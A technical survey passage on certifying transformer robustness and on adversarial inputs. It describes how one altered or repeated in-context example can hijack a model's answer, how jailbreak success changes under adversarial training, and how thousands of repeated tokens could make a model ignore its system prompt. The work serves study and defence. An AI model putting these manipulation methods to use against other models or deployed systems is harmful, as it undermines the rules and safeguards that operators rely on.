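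A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only small changes around one input, can be much lower than the global one. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the local constant using the attention weights. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a query's largest and second-largest weights, a small change in its scores changes its weights by at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$ times as much.

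| Attention weights | Limit on the factor |
|---|---|
| One token has 99%, another 1% | 0.02 |
| Two tokens have 50% each | 0.5 |
| Ten tokens have 10% each | 0.1 |
| 1,000 tokens have 0.1% each | 0.001 |

Attention is therefore most sensitive when two tokens split most of the weight, and least sensitive when one token dominates or the weight is spread thin. In ViT-L, a large image model, Yudin and colleagues' limit for a whole head was tighter than the earlier ones they compared it with, but it applies only near one input. A free string could move the attention from the first row of the table to the second, so a proof would have to show that the weights stay concentrated for every free string.

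Differences can also compound as a model writes out its reasoning. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each step multiplies the difference from the previous step by at most $\gamma$ and adds at most $C$ times the difference in the question. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the bound on the resulting difference approaches $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference in the question, so even endless reasoning may not remove the question's effect. If $\gamma$ were 2, the multiplier would exceed a million times $C$ after 20 steps. The paper assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1 in well-trained models, based on estimates from real models rather than a proof. It also treats each step as a continuous vector, whereas a model that writes tokens can switch abruptly from one to another.

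### Relaxations and branch and bound

Most research on certifying transformers is about whether a prediction stays the same when the input vectors change slightly. Tracking only the range of each number loses information about how the numbers vary together. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, ranges alone place $x - x$ between −2 and 2, even though it is always 0. Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each quantity above and below with linear functions of the input, so the two copies of $x$ cancel.

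Attention scores are harder to bound because they contain products. Suppose a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes that always lie on or above the product $qk$ are

$$q - k + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad k - q + 1 .$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1. The first plane gives 3, while the second gives exactly −1. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the product is also −1, but the first plane is exact and the second gives 3. Earlier verifiers always used the same plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses a weighted average of the two, which is also a valid bound. An optimiser adjusts the weights for every product until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

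The researchers tested this on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, allowing the vector of one word to move. The new method certified about the same distance as the older one with one layer, but up to 3.6 times the distance with six, because tighter limits in each layer also tighten those in the layers after it. Most of these models used a simplified normalisation that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which removes one source of loose limits.

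Branch and bound splits an inconclusive problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), it usually splits functions made of straight pieces where the pieces meet. A ReLU, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is exactly linear in each case. But 40 undecided ReLUs can lead to $2^{40}$ cases, or about a trillion. Softmax is curved everywhere, so splitting reduces the error in the bounds without removing it.

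Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared branch and bound with their exact softmax step on small models, all with a single attention block. On one model with four tokens, branch and bound proved 50% of the cases with a limit of 600 seconds each, while their method proved 62.5% in less than a tenth of a second per case. Results also depended heavily on the task. When pixels could change by up to 0.03, their method certified 92.5% of the correctly classified images for a model that told handwritten zeros from ones, but only 1.2% for a model that recognised all ten digits.

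### The largest models certified so far

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended certification to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). Its method keeps the products in the attention scores exact and uses the fact that attention weights sum to one.

This second step can settle cases that separate ranges can't. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Considered separately, the ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the three minimums already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

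The same calculation gives a guaranteed minimum for the attention share of any group of tokens. It can also prove that the token a head attends to most stays the same. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that attend to repeated words. When every input number could move by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the top token for one head on all 60 test prompts, but for the other head on only one prompt. At 0.002, they could not certify either head.

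For several layers, the method approximates the whole stack at once with a linear function around the original input. This avoids multiplying together a bound from each layer, but it requires a bound on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound, but their reported runs use a sampled estimate with a safety factor because the proven bound is much looser. In a four-layer test model, it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. The paper calls the results sound, and a search of 450 cases found no counterexample, but the multi-layer results are not proofs in the sense that Algorithm 1 aims for, because sampling can miss the worst case.

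In GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41% of cases as stable, and a search for counterexamples showed that at most 91% could be. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

The permitted movements were also tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the region they certify contains no text except the original. A proof that a model is overwhelmed must cover every vocabulary token at every free position, and expanding the region that far would make the limits much looser. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that existing guarantees for models much larger than GPT-2 cover filters around the model, statistical behaviour or monitored actions rather than the network's own worst case.

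### Proofs based on how a model works

Another approach shortens the proof by using an explanation of what the trained model does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applies this approach to small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of $k$ numbers. These "max-of-k" models have one layer and one attention head, with no feed-forward network or normalisation. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

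There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so running the model on all of them is a proof. For lists of 20 numbers, there are about $10^{36}$, but the model's structure makes most of these runs unnecessary. As in the complete test for one head, the correct answer beats a rival exactly when a sum with one term per position is positive. So if we ignore position effects and fix the last number, the maximum and the rival, the worst list repeats one other number in every remaining position. These four numbers have at most $64^4$ combinations, or about 17 million, however long the list is.

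Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy over all lists, so they allow some failures. For example, if a list contains nineteen 62s and one 63, and the 63 gets twice the attention of each 62, it still receives less than 10% of the total, so the model may answer 62 instead of 63. Random lists are rarely this extreme, so a model can fail on such lists and still have high accuracy.

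This approach is hard to extend to deep models because an explanation never accounts for the weights completely, and the proof can use only the size of the unexplained remainder to bound its effect. Gross and colleagues identify the way these errors compound as a key challenge.

### Undecidable and intractable questions

Better limits can't solve every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer accepts any input. Many other questions reduce to this one. For example, to check that a model accepts only texts containing a certain keyword, one can ask whether it accepts any text without that keyword.

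Sälzer and colleagues prove that, for a class of encoders with hard attention, it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts any input, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every encoder in the class. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether some triangle of tiles, of any size, has the required first and last tiles and obeys given rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. For each puzzle, they construct a four-layer transformer that reads a list of tiles and accepts only valid solutions. Its position vectors contain the running sums 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which let it compute each tile's row and column, and its attention heads look up the neighbouring tiles. A program that could decide whether any such transformer accepts an input could therefore solve every such puzzle, which is known to be impossible.

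The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Input length | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Hard attention, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | The same, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most $n$ | Any class that includes the exact-arithmetic models above | Decidable, but at least NP-hard |
| Unlimited | Fixed precision, softmax or hard attention, repeating position vectors | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
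| Unlimited | Fixed precision, position vectors that need not repeat, numbers capped at a maximum | NEXPTIME-hard |

No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and for NEXPTIME-hard problems, provably none exists. With a length limit $n$, the problem's difficulty depends on how one writes $n$. A limit of one million takes seven digits or a million tally marks. The problem is NP-hard when running time is measured relative to the number of tally marks, and NEXPTIME-hard when it is measured relative to the number of digits.

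In principle, a program can always decide whether a model is overwhelmed by trying every free string, because the definition limits the string's length. The tiling construction shows that deciding this can still be hard. We treat the last tile as the query token and the tiles before it as the free string, and leave the fixed string empty. The transformer rejects every invalid list, so it gives the same answer for all free strings exactly when the puzzle has no solution within the length limit.

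Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given transformer and task is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. For every 3-SAT problem, they construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the conditions have a solution. The problem stays NP-complete for a single question and answer, and under greedy decoding. The proof assumes that the model is part of the problem's input and that the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. With that limit, a proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model.

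Finding a string that overwhelms a model may be harder still. A proposed string has to overwhelm the model for every free string, so running the model once can't confirm that it does. Neither paper settles the complexity of this problem.

### What hardness means for a particular model

These results rule out a method that is both correct and fast on every model in the class. For the NP-hard cases, this relies on the standard assumption that P is not equal to NP. The results don't establish how hard a proof is for a particular trained model. The hard cases are transformers built to check puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar. For one layer with a single head and standard normalisation, the complete test described earlier is fast.

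The results also don't rule out incomplete methods, as Sälzer and colleagues point out for their undecidability theorem. A sound algorithm can avoid the difficulty by answering "inconclusive" in the hard cases. It could still succeed on most models of practical interest, but we can't tell from hardness theorems whether it would.

Hardness offers little protection against designed inputs either. Someone looking for a harmful prompt needs only one that works on one model, but a guarantee must cover every free string. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some of the puzzle-checking transformers are overwhelmed but have no short proof of it in any proof system.

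## Examples in the prompt that provably decide the answer

An overwhelmed model is insensitive to part of its input. In the opposite failure, a small, deliberately designed part of the input decides the answer. The clearest proofs of this concern in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

In the standard test case, the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a new input $x_q$. Each $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, and its label $y$ is the dot product of $x$ with a hidden weight vector, which changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict the label of $x_q$.

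### One changed example

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, analyse a one-layer model with linear attention, which weights tokens by their raw scores instead of applying softmax. Each example is one token that holds both $x$ and $y$. After training, the model's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i\, y_i, \qquad k_i = x_i^\top W x_q ,$$

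where $W$ is a learned matrix. This is the same prediction that one step of gradient descent on the examples would give, starting from zero weights.

The factor $k_i$ doesn't depend on the labels, so adding $d$ to one label adds $d\,k_i/N$ to the prediction. With 20 examples and a factor of 0.5, shifting the prediction by 10 requires

$$d = \frac{10 \times 20}{0.5} = 400 .$$

The attacker can force any other output in the same way unless $k_i$ is zero, which has probability zero for randomly drawn inputs. Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing any single example is enough to do this at every stage of training. The attacker can keep an ordinary $x$ and choose the label, or keep any nonzero label and choose $x$.

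The replacement is usually an obvious outlier. With 40 examples and inputs of 20 standard normal numbers, training makes $W$ about 0.66 times the identity matrix. Labels have a typical size of 4.5, and shifting the prediction by 10 takes a label change of about 136. Getting the same shift by changing $x$ instead means moving it by about 30, or seven times its usual length. The model is vulnerable because a single gradient step doesn't include a check for outliers.

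If inputs and labels are bounded, one example's influence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, as in Hahn's result for softmax. Hijacking a long prompt with a single example therefore depends on inputs that can be arbitrarily large. A language model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### How softmax changes the result

A softmax head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output can't leave their convex hull, as *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) points out. If the values are labels between −1 and 1, no change to the inputs can push the output outside that range. With linear attention, an example with the label 1 can produce any output if its $x$ is large enough.

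An extreme label, however, widens the range of possible outputs. If a head gives an example 5% of its attention, adding 200 to that example's label adds 10 to the output. Softmax therefore prevents arbitrary outputs only when the labels are bounded.

Several heads together can also leave the range. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that trained softmax models develop positive and negative heads, which favour opposite examples and enter the output with opposite signs. Suppose two such heads have scores $\beta x_i^\top x_q$ and $-\beta x_i^\top x_q$, and the model outputs $c$ times the difference between their averages. With labels between −1 and 1 and $c = 5$, the output can be anywhere between −10 and 10. When $\beta$ is small, the difference is approximately

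$$\frac{2\beta c}{N}\sum_i \big(x_i^\top x_q - \text{average}\big)\, y_i ,$$

which is the linear-attention formula with the average score subtracted. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) likewise finds that softmax attention behaves like linear attention on very long prompts.

Linear and softmax transformers that behave similarly on ordinary prompts can behave differently on corrupted ones. In the experiments of *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025), the accuracy of linear transformers dropped sharply when more than half of the examples were outliers, but the accuracy of softmax transformers did not.

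### Attacks on trained softmax models

Anwar and colleagues also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on the regression task, using 40 examples per prompt. They then searched for changes to the examples that would make a model give the answer for a different hidden weight vector. In an eight-layer model, changing one input $x$ was usually enough, but attacks on labels generally had to change several of them.

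The difficulty with labels may come partly from the search, which had a fixed number of steps. Attacks on a single label also did poorly against ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, even though changing one label can produce any output there too. This is because the least-squares prediction is linear in the labels, and it holds unless the changed label's coefficient is zero.

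Anwar and colleagues used these attacks to test whether linear transformers are a good model of larger, GPT-2-style transformers. Attacks computed from the linear-attention formula worked on trained linear transformers. On the GPT-2-style models, they caused large errors but didn't produce the attacker's chosen answer, which suggests that those models don't simply perform one gradient step. Attacks also transferred poorly between the GPT-2-style models and least squares. They often failed to transfer even between two GPT-2-style models of the same design trained from different random starting points.

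Adding layers gave no consistent protection. Longer prompts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could change a fixed proportion of them. This fits the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues, in which the fraction of changed tokens matters rather than their number.

### Misleading examples that are correct

Accurate examples can also mislead a model. GPT-2 completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". When the prompt first repeats the true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball, the model may answer "basketball" instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, report that the switch took two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and 11 in the 36-layer version.

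They explain the effect with a classification task, where an input's label is 1 or −1 depending on its side of a hidden boundary. To build an example, the attacker moves the query onto the boundary and gives it the opposite label, then repeats this example $N$ times. The opposite label would be correct for an input just across the boundary, and an input on the boundary is the limiting case.

Li and colleagues prove that a linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent on the examples, starting from weights memorised in training. They also derive the best starting point and step size. The best step size shrinks as $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of examples per training prompt.

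Suppose the query's true label is 1. Its prediction is the sum of the prediction for the boundary example and a contribution from the query's distance to the boundary. The repeated examples pull the first part towards −1 and leave the second unchanged. After $L$ steps, the fraction of the original gap to −1 that remains is

$$\left(1 - \frac{u}{L}\right)^L ,$$

where $u$ is proportional to $Np/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table takes $u = 1$, an initial prediction of 0 for the boundary example and a contribution of 0.7 from the distance.

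| Layers | Gap remaining | Prediction for the query | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −0.30 | no |
| 2 | 25% | −0.05 | no |
| 4 | 32% | 0.02 | yes |
| 8 | 34% | 0.04 | yes |
| Unlimited | 37% | 0.07 | yes |

Adding layers therefore helps, but most of the gain comes from the first few. With twice as many hijacking examples, the prediction is wrong at every depth. Li and colleagues' bound on the error rate contains the same expression and also falls as the training prompts get longer.

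In experiments, the accuracy of linear transformers fell towards 50% as the number of hijacking examples grew, but it fell more slowly in deeper models and in those trained on longer prompts. Models with the GPT-2 architecture trained on the same task were also more robust when they had more layers.

For pretrained GPT-2, the evidence that depth itself helps is weaker, because the deeper versions are also wider and have more parameters. The averages also exclude cases where the answer stayed the same for every number of repetitions that fit in the context window, so they probably understate the robustness of the models for which this happened most often.

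Anwar and colleagues found no such benefit from depth, but their attacker searches for the most damaging change to each model, whereas Li and colleagues use the same kind of example against every model. Smaller steps may help against a fixed disturbance but not against an attacker who adapts to the model.

### Does a larger model resist better?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider an attacker who shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$, rather than editing particular examples. For one layer of linear attention, they bound the expected loss by

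$$\text{normal loss} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{p}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $m$ is the length of each attention head's vectors. For a given increase in loss, the tolerable shift then grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, so heads four times as large would tolerate twice the shift.

Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the link to size depends on the factor $\sqrt{p/m}$, which comes from an assumed relation between head size and sensitivity. They also assume that the trained model performs ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights, but the ridge regression formula doesn't contain $m$. One layer of linear attention can't perform ridge regression exactly, because that would require inverting a matrix computed from the prompt's examples, and $W$ is the same for every prompt.

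The paper also tests 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters, flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt and measuring the largest fraction of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. With eight examples, this fraction was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated slightly more flipped labels than the 7-billion one, 0.60 against 0.57.

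These figures are hard to interpret. Those above 0.5 lie outside the stated test range. A model that keeps giving the original answers when most labels are flipped may also be relying on prior knowledge instead of the examples. Zhang and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness" and found signs of it on a sentiment task. Across all 21 models, robustness correlated strongly with accuracy on unflipped prompts (0.90), partly because a model that scores below 70% on those prompts can't pass the test at any flipped fraction.

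### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks as it learns, gave clearer gains in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. Training on attacks that changed three examples also protected models against attacks that changed seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Accuracy on normal prompts fell moderately after training against label attacks and very little after training against input attacks.

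*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial training can be necessary when the examples in the prompt are clean and the attacker shifts the query. A deep enough linear transformer trained this way approaches the lowest possible error under attack, even on new tasks, as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. Standard training generally leaves the error above that minimum, even with unlimited data.

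The gap arises because standard training relies on features that are precise but easy to disturb. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label with variance 1, and another averages 0.1 with variance 0.01. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. The best classifier under attack adds a constant to both variances before dividing. If the attacker can shift the query by 0.13, that constant is 0.1 and the two weights are equal.

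| Classifier | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | 8% | 31% |
| Best under attack | 14% | 18% |

Kumano found a similar trade-off in six-layer softmax transformers that classify images. On the Caltech-256 image collection, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 62% and lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 75%.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also considers attacks on the examples, but limits how far each input can move. It studies training that perturbs the model's embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. In the earlier case with 40 examples, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the embedding leaves inputs unchanged, the paper's solution reduces $W$ from 0.66 to 0.15 times the identity. The label change needed to shift the prediction by 10 then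 rises from about 136 to 585. But the average prediction on clean prompts also falls from 66% to 15% of the true value, because every example has less influence.

Fu and Wang argue that their linear model resembles a language model because both embed their inputs with a matrix and train on perturbed embeddings. They trained six language models this way and tested them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For Mistral-7B, the training cut the success rate of one common attack from 75% to 7%, but the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions also fell, from 91% to 16%. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 71% to 21% and the win rate from 91% to 77%.

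Their theory also predicts that a model is more robust if its embedding matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts. Adding a penalty to encourage this raised Mistral's score to 29% with almost the same attack success, but it made Vicuna-7B slightly easier to attack. The runs with the penalty also put less weight on the safety part of the training objective, which could explain a higher score. Changing the penalty's strength had little effect, so these experiments are weak evidence that the mechanism in the linear model also operates in language models.

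## What the proofs say about systems in use

Stambler and colleagues propose four uses for proofs of overwhelming: finding inputs that force wrong answers, showing that a model can ignore its instructions, proving that no prompt of a given length makes a model compute a certain function, and measuring a model's power by how rarely fixed strings overwhelm it. The proofs described so far don't achieve any of these for a language model in everyday use.

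### The four proposed uses

Proving that an input forces wrong answers requires showing that the fixed string overwhelms the model and that the right answer differs between two allowed free strings. The second part is easy for bug-finding because some 30-token snippets contain bugs and others don't. A single run can show that a model misses one bug. The proof covers all snippets, so if the model answers "no bug" after every one, it misses every bug that fits into 30 tokens. Stambler and colleagues' proofs for reordered text don't identify errors of this kind, because their model predicts the next token of news text rather than answering a question.

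To prove that a model ignores its instructions, one treats the instruction as the free string and shows that the next token is the same for every instruction of a given length. Safety evaluators often need to know only whether one particular rule still affects a reply, which they can test by running the model with and without that rule. A proof would support the broader claim that no rewording of the rule could have helped.

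In the third use, the prompt is the free string. One data string that overwhelms the model and produces a wrong answer is enough to show that no prompt of a given length makes the model compute a function. Suppose 500 bits have odd parity, and the model predicts "even" whatever 30-token prompt follows them. Then no such prompt makes the model compute parity. If the bits had even parity, the same proof would not settle whether such a prompt exists. The predicted token must also be an answer. If it is "Let", as in "Let me count the ones", the prompt could still influence the reasoning that follows.

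Existing impossibility results of this kind use other methods. For example, Rajaraman and colleagues' limit on parity holds for every prompt but doesn't extend to deep models.

The fourth use requires knowing how often fixed strings overwhelm a model, and Algorithm 1 can only bound that frequency. Suppose it proves that 60 of 100 randomly chosen fixed strings overwhelm a model, and a search finds free strings that change the prediction for another 25, which shows that those 25 don't overwhelm it. The true number is then between 60 and 75. Comparing models by the number of proven cases would be misleading, because the limits get looser with depth. The algorithm would prove fewer cases for a deeper model and make it look more powerful, even if fixed strings overwhelmed both models equally often. A low frequency isn't always a good sign either, since a good model often has reason to ignore irrelevant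 text.

Kövér and colleagues also give a minimum for the number of strings whose answer no single flip changes. For a transformer with random weights, $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ numbers, there are almost surely at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings of length $N$, once $N$ is large enough. With 512 numbers and 12 layers, this is about $N^{16.3}$. If the theorem already applied at $N = 1{,}000$, it would guarantee about $10^{49}$ such strings out of $10^{301}$, which is a negligible fraction. Overwhelming is also a stronger condition, because it covers changes to the whole free string.

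### When the system prompt comes first

In the definition of overwhelming, the free string comes after the fixed one. But in a chat, the system prompt comes before the user's text, so a proof that the model ignores its system prompt needs the free string to come first.

With one layer, the order of the fixed and free strings makes little difference. The query token reads the other tokens' embeddings directly, so Algorithm 1 would only need different positions for the free tokens. With more layers, the order matters because a fixed string that comes second can relay information about the free string to the query token.

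The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues covers this order, since the changed tokens can be anywhere except the last position. Xiang's forgetting theorem also gives a rate. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves a special case in which a prefix of $k$ tokens is followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the final vector approaches the one the model would compute for a single copy with no prefix.

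This limit is the same for every prefix. So if the model has a positive margin after the single token, enough copies of that token overwhelm the model, with the prefix as the free string. The result also covers prefixes of different lengths at once, whereas the continuity theorem compares inputs of equal length.

The proof for one layer is short, because all the copies have the same value vector and only the prefix's share of attention matters. Before the feed-forward network, the distance from the limit is at most

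$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is the largest gap between attention scores. For a 30-token system prompt with $r = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, about 4,400 copies bring this below 0.1. With $\delta = 17$, a typical score spread in the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, it takes over 14 billion.

### Protecting a system prompt without ignoring the user

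For a defender, the system prompt is the fixed string and the user's text is the free string. If the system prompt provably overwhelmed the model, no user text of the permitted length, including an ordinary question, could change the first token of the reply. If the proof covered the entire reply, every user would get the same reply.

A useful guarantee must therefore cover fewer inputs or a weaker property. A developer could hold most of the input constant and let only one field vary. For example, a bank might want a proof that no 10 tokens in the name field can change a model's decision on a loan application.

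A weaker property is that a forbidden token never gets the highest logit. Suppose two permitted tokens have logits of 6 and 5.9 and the forbidden one has 2. If no logit can move by more than 1.9, the permitted tokens may change places, but the forbidden token reaches at most 3.9 while the first permitted token stays at 4.1 or above. The margin criterion would require a worst-case deviation below 0.05 here, because it protects the order of the top two tokens. However, many rules, such as "Don't give medical advice", concern the meaning of a whole reply and don't translate into a condition on one token.

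Zhu and Yuan (2026) found a similar trade-off in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* when they reminded models of earlier rules. Putting the active rules in front of each request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But when the user had since changed a rule, an outdated reminder made the models follow the old rule in 74% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero.

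Developers can also enforce a rule outside the model. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle during a task of hundreds of steps. By the time the arm gets close, the model's context contains tens of thousands of tokens, with the rule near the beginning. Separate tools therefore store the obstacle's position and check the route before the arm moves. Adding text to the context cannot weaken this check, but it works only for rules that a program can test.

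### Differences between the theorem and a running system

Rounding can both remove and create differences. Xiang found attention weights too small for 32-bit arithmetic, and a computer may store these as zero, so that the tokens they belong to have no direct effect through that head. Rounding can also erase small updates to the residual stream. In bfloat16, for example, adding any positive number below about 0.0039 to 1 still gives 1.

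Rounding can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger, so a complete proof would have to bound the rounding error at every step. Changing the number format or compressing the weights would require calculating these bounds again.

When a model samples its reply, small changes in probability can add up over many tokens. Xiang proves that, given the same reply so far, replacing the prompt changes the probability of any event at the next token by at most $\varepsilon$. Over the next $m$ tokens, the change is at most $m\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the chance that a 100-token reply contains a refusal can change by at most 10 percentage points. For a 1,000-token reply, the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than that.

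Chat templates help by fixing the query token, but they often add several tokens between the user's text and the reply. In a one-layer proof, these tokens count as fixed, but in a deeper model they can carry information about the user's text. Some reasoning models begin every reply with the same marker, so every system prompt trivially overwhelms them at the first token, and a meaningful proof would have to start later in the reply.

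A proof requires the exact fixed string, but with retrieval and tools, nobody knows in advance what a search will return. Treating the results as free text could add thousands of free tokens, while treating them as fixed requires a new proof for each search. A tool can also restore an old instruction by rereading it from a file, which puts the instruction close to the query token.

Many systems shorten long conversations by replacing earlier text with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that summaries retain more constraints when the input is shorter. Summarising sooner keeps each input shorter but requires more summaries over a long session, and the study measured single summaries rather than the overall effect of repeated ones.

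### Do models lose early instructions?

Models often follow early instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models and kinds of instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that in 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested fading attention to the system prompt as a cause.

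*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules from real chats such as "Don't use any pronouns." With one rule given at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average from the first turn to the last. With three rules given at the start, the share that followed all of them fell by 38%. When the rules arrived one at a time, that share fell by 63%, partly because the models had only one rule to follow at first. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the declines were up to 12% in the easier settings, 25% with three rules from the start and 40% when they arrived one at a time.

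Some of this loss may not be caused by attention. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers used a sliding window, which may have removed the rule from the model's input.

When a new rule replaced the old one, compliance returned to its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. Dilution alone can't explain this either. If all attention scores were equal, a new rule in a long conversation would get as small a share of attention as an old one of the same length. The recovery suggests that the models favour recent instructions.

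*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that models can stop obeying prohibitions as a conversation gets longer while still following requirements. Twelve models worked through a software problem after reading a file with eight formatting rules. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, the share of Mistral Large 3's replies that obeyed a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but all of its replies still included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules at any length.

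Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but both kinds of rule came from the same short file, so dilution should have weakened both. They may differ because a model can copy a required phrase from its own earlier replies, while obeying a prohibition adds no phrase for it to copy.

The tool descriptions added about 10,000 tokens. In tests on two other models, Gamage replaced them with descriptions of similar length that had nothing to do with cloud software. By this comparison, the content of the original descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the added failures, so length accounted for at most 38%.

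Zhu and Yuan gave seven models one rule to follow throughout the conversation and tested them between turns 3 and 12. The table shows the share of replies that both followed the rule and answered the request.

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | All five turns tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 92% | 96% | 96% |
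| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 96% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 62.4% |

The average fell only from 91% at turn 3 to 90% at turn 12. Each figure for a single turn is based on 25 replies, so most of the changes in the table amount to one reply. The 54% for Gemini can't be right, because no whole number of replies out of 25 gives 54%. The paper's scores for each kind of rule don't match its totals either, so the finer details are unreliable. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 moved the scores of the three models tested by at most 2.1 points.

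In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when the researchers asked in a copy of the same conversation. This doesn't strictly rule out overwhelming, because the added question changes the fixed string, but it shows that the rule could still affect the output when a question called for it. In longer tests of six models, compliance with numerical rules fell to 79% at turn 50, although every model could still recall the rules. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, which suggests that the models made errors in carrying out the rule rather than losing information.

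Other studies found no steady decline. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept all 12 tracked facts through 140 turns and a DeepSeek model through 200. The test was fairly easy because the facts recurred during the conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off and that reminders reduced it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn.

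These results are compatible with the forgetting theorem, which doesn't cover the effect that an instruction has through the model's own replies.

### Why models fail to repeat a word

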